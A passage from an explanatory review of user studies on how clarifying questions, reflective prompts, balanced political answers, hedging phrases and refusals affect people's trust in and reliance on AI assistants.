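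Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who answer a question and see their reply reflected in the plan may feel that part of the decision is settled, much as people in conversation move on once they have established common ground. Or people may skim a paragraph that follows their own choice because it looks well suited to them. When the assistant didn't ask a question, it picked a preference at random, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of getting a more personal answer. The researchers suspect both contributed.

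### What participants said about their own trust

The post-study questionnaire included three items from a standard scale of trust in automated systems. The two groups' answers to these items did not differ significantly. Yet 81% of the people who had answered clarifying questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more.

Both results can be accurate, because the standard items were about the assistant and the other item was about its answer. But the other item is weaker evidence, because it required people to judge an effect on themselves when they had never used the version without questions, and its wording may have encouraged them to agree. The comparison between groups avoids both problems, although with 90 people in each group it could have missed a small difference in trust.

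A company that tracked only trust scores would have missed the change in how carefully people checked. Asking people about their checking may not work much better. In this study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

The decisions also had no real consequences, since participants did not have to live in the flat or wait for the mounting bracket. People may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

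### When questions help and when they annoy

Participants rated the clarifying questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But the questions were unusually good, because the researchers generated three candidates for each part of a decision, kept the one they rated highest, and gave each question two options with the drawbacks spelled out. One option for the earbuds, for example, was a pair that can't fall off but stays clamped to the head for the whole ride.

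Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study of web search by Zou and colleagues, in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore further and improved their searches, while poor ones hindered users. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) examines which features of clarifying questions in search lead to higher satisfaction. Satisfaction was higher with questions that were longer, positive in tone, subjective or focused on one aspect of a topic. The paper also notes earlier findings that badly timed or inappropriate questions frustrate users.

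According to Zheng and colleagues, Jung and colleagues found in 2026 that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence in a system but may demand more mental effort. The increase in trust conflicts somewhat with the flat trust scores in Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how researchers measure trust.

The acceptable number of questions also seems to vary. Herlihy and colleagues thought no sensible user would tolerate more than three, but people with health worries may be more patient. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people who brought their own health questions, such as unexplained weight gain or daily headaches. In one set of interviews, ten people tried a chatbot that answered at once and another instructed to ask four to ten questions first. Participants valued the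 questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

The Google team then built a "Wayfinding AI", which seeks out missing details, and compared it with the ordinary Gemini model it was based on. The 130 participants used both in random order, for at least three minutes each, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers and how efficiently it got them useful information.

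The questions may not fully explain the Wayfinding AI's favorable results. The system also displayed its best answer so far in a separate panel, so users could read something useful while they supplied details. Sayres and colleagues asked for six ratings of each system, but none was about trust.

### Questions that make people reconsider

Some systems ask questions for a different purpose. A reflective question comes with an answer and prompts the user to examine it.

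*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested reflective questions in a meal-planning task for people with diabetes. Each of 108 participants made 20 decisions. For each one, they chose on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 got AI-written questions that prompted them to think about the suggestion. Other groups got explanations in words or pictures, the AI's level of confidence, a record of its past performance, or a chance to enter their own confidence.

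When the AI was wrong, participants who had first chosen correctly switched to a wrong answer 94 times out of 203. Reflective questions didn't significantly improve participants' decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions lowered trust because they took more effort and made people scrutinise the advice more closely.

The evidence for that fall in trust is weak because each group was small. Average trust also fell in the group that got written explanations, from 5.17 to 4.89, and in the group that saw the AI's confidence, from 5.22 to 5.00, though neither change was statistically significant. Some loss of trust may come from watching the AI make mistakes. Lower trust could even be an improvement, since the AI was wrong on more than a fifth of the decisions.

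Zheng and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of question, but haven't tested this. An assistant could ask about the user's preferences, propose a schedule, and then ask the user to compare it with their deadline. Because this would take effort, they would reserve it for points where a mistake matters.

### Political slant and balanced answers

When a request is subjective, a user may distrust a model for taking a side. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) describes the study for Stanford's business school in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

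For 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. People rated Google's models as the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model gave a case for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and wrote that there was "no widespread consensus" on the issue. According to Harrison, people trusted the more neutral answers more and said they were more likely to consider using the models that wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans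 view LLMs* (2025) reports that the neutrality instruction reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and raised satisfaction.

This is the best evidence that presenting a contested question as contested can increase trust. It doesn't show that acknowledging the disagreement caused the increase, because the neutral answers also contained different arguments and more cautious language, such as "balance" and "complex". People were also judging answers on a screen, and their stated interest in using a model may not predict whether they would use it.

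Hall warns that an answer can seem neutral without being accurate, and that models that always stay neutral could reinforce the status quo.

Smaller experiments suggest that disagreement lowers trust more clearly than balance raises it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's views, opposed them or gave a balanced account. The balanced chatbot had the highest average trust rating (5.49), followed by the reinforcing one (5.17) and the opposing one (4.56). The balanced and reinforcing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the opposing one, but the paper reports no significant difference between them, so a model could earn nearly as much trust by agreeing with everyone as by giving balanced accounts.

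Users' expectations also matter. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots with a stated political identity. They trusted AI less when a chatbot from their own side disagreed with them than when it agreed, and trust was also lower when a chatbot from the other side agreed with them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The same conversations reduced polarisation, so a developer who aimed only for high trust might avoid conversations that do some good.

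Users can also trust a balanced answer too much. In interviews for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who had used a chatbot for voting advice mostly described its comparison of the parties as balanced. They had taken its recommendations at face value until the interviewers reminded them that the chatbot might be inaccurate.

Users' trust may also depend on what they already believe. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that participants trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. After reading the exchanges, the researchers suggest that people often framed political questions to match their existing beliefs, and so got answers they liked. Participants also trusted answers to factual questions more than answers to non-factual ones. Perhaps people discount answers that rest on opinion, even without a warning from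 the model.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can also signal doubt with a short phrase. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". One of the four groups had no AI, but all participants could search the web.

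| | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Compared with no hedges, they made people less keen to use the AI but didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, none of them statistically significant in these comparisons.

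On questions where the AI hedged in the first person, people relied less on its answer and searched more themselves. The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because half of the answers were wrong, which made any reason to check useful. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have wasted people's time. The group with no AI was the most accurate and finished fastest.

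*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows how much the exact wording can matter. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues found a much smaller difference, perhaps because their participants also saw a full explanation with links.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that participants were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared answers, some true and some false. For most participants, the AI declined to answer two or four of the questions.

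Explaining refusals helped only when refusals were rare. When a system refused twice, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who disliked uncertainty in general rated the refusing systems lower overall.

Refusing some questions also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues had rotated the refusals across questions, and half of the remaining answers were false, so a refusal was no sign that the other answers were reliable. A model's answers might seem more accurate if it refused only when it lacked the facts.

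### Does failing to ask or acknowledge opinion damage trust?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling users that a question is a matter of opinion, and no published experiment appears to do so. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same answer about the death penalty and telling only one group that the question depends partly on values. They could then compare how much people in each group trusted the answer, whether they repeated it as fact and whether they looked for other views.

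An expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" is a poor substitute for telling users that a question depends on values, because it means only that the model may have its facts wrong. Some refusals in the study by Nahar and colleagues came a little closer, explaining that the AI had found "conflicting information". People responded no differently to these than to refusals explaining that the AI had found too little information. But the questions were factual, and the researchers had left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion.

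The evidence on failing to ask clarifying questions is more direct, and it doesn't show the predicted damage. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who used the assistant that never asked were less satisfied and felt less well understood, but they were not measurably less trusting. They also checked its answers more carefully, which protected them from some of its mistakes.

The participants in these studies are not typical of all chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues required participants to speak English as a first language and to have completed at least 200 studies on the recruitment site, and 147 of their 180 participants used AI tools daily or weekly. Kim and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Nahar and colleagues did too, and almost three-quarters of their participants used AI at least a few times a week. People who use these tools so often may already have decided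 how much to trust them, and the few answers they see in an experiment may not change their minds.

The sessions were also short. The typical participant finished in about 17 minutes in Zheng and colleagues' and Nahar and colleagues' experiments, and in about 20 minutes in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Damage to trust may take longer to appear, because a user usually has to find out that a guess was wrong. Someone who relies on a faulty plan for a lock learns of the mistake when the bracket fails to arrive, perhaps a week after the chat.

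Zheng and colleagues came close to measuring this. After participants had rated their trust, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked whether participants had noticed it, but didn't repeat the trust questions.
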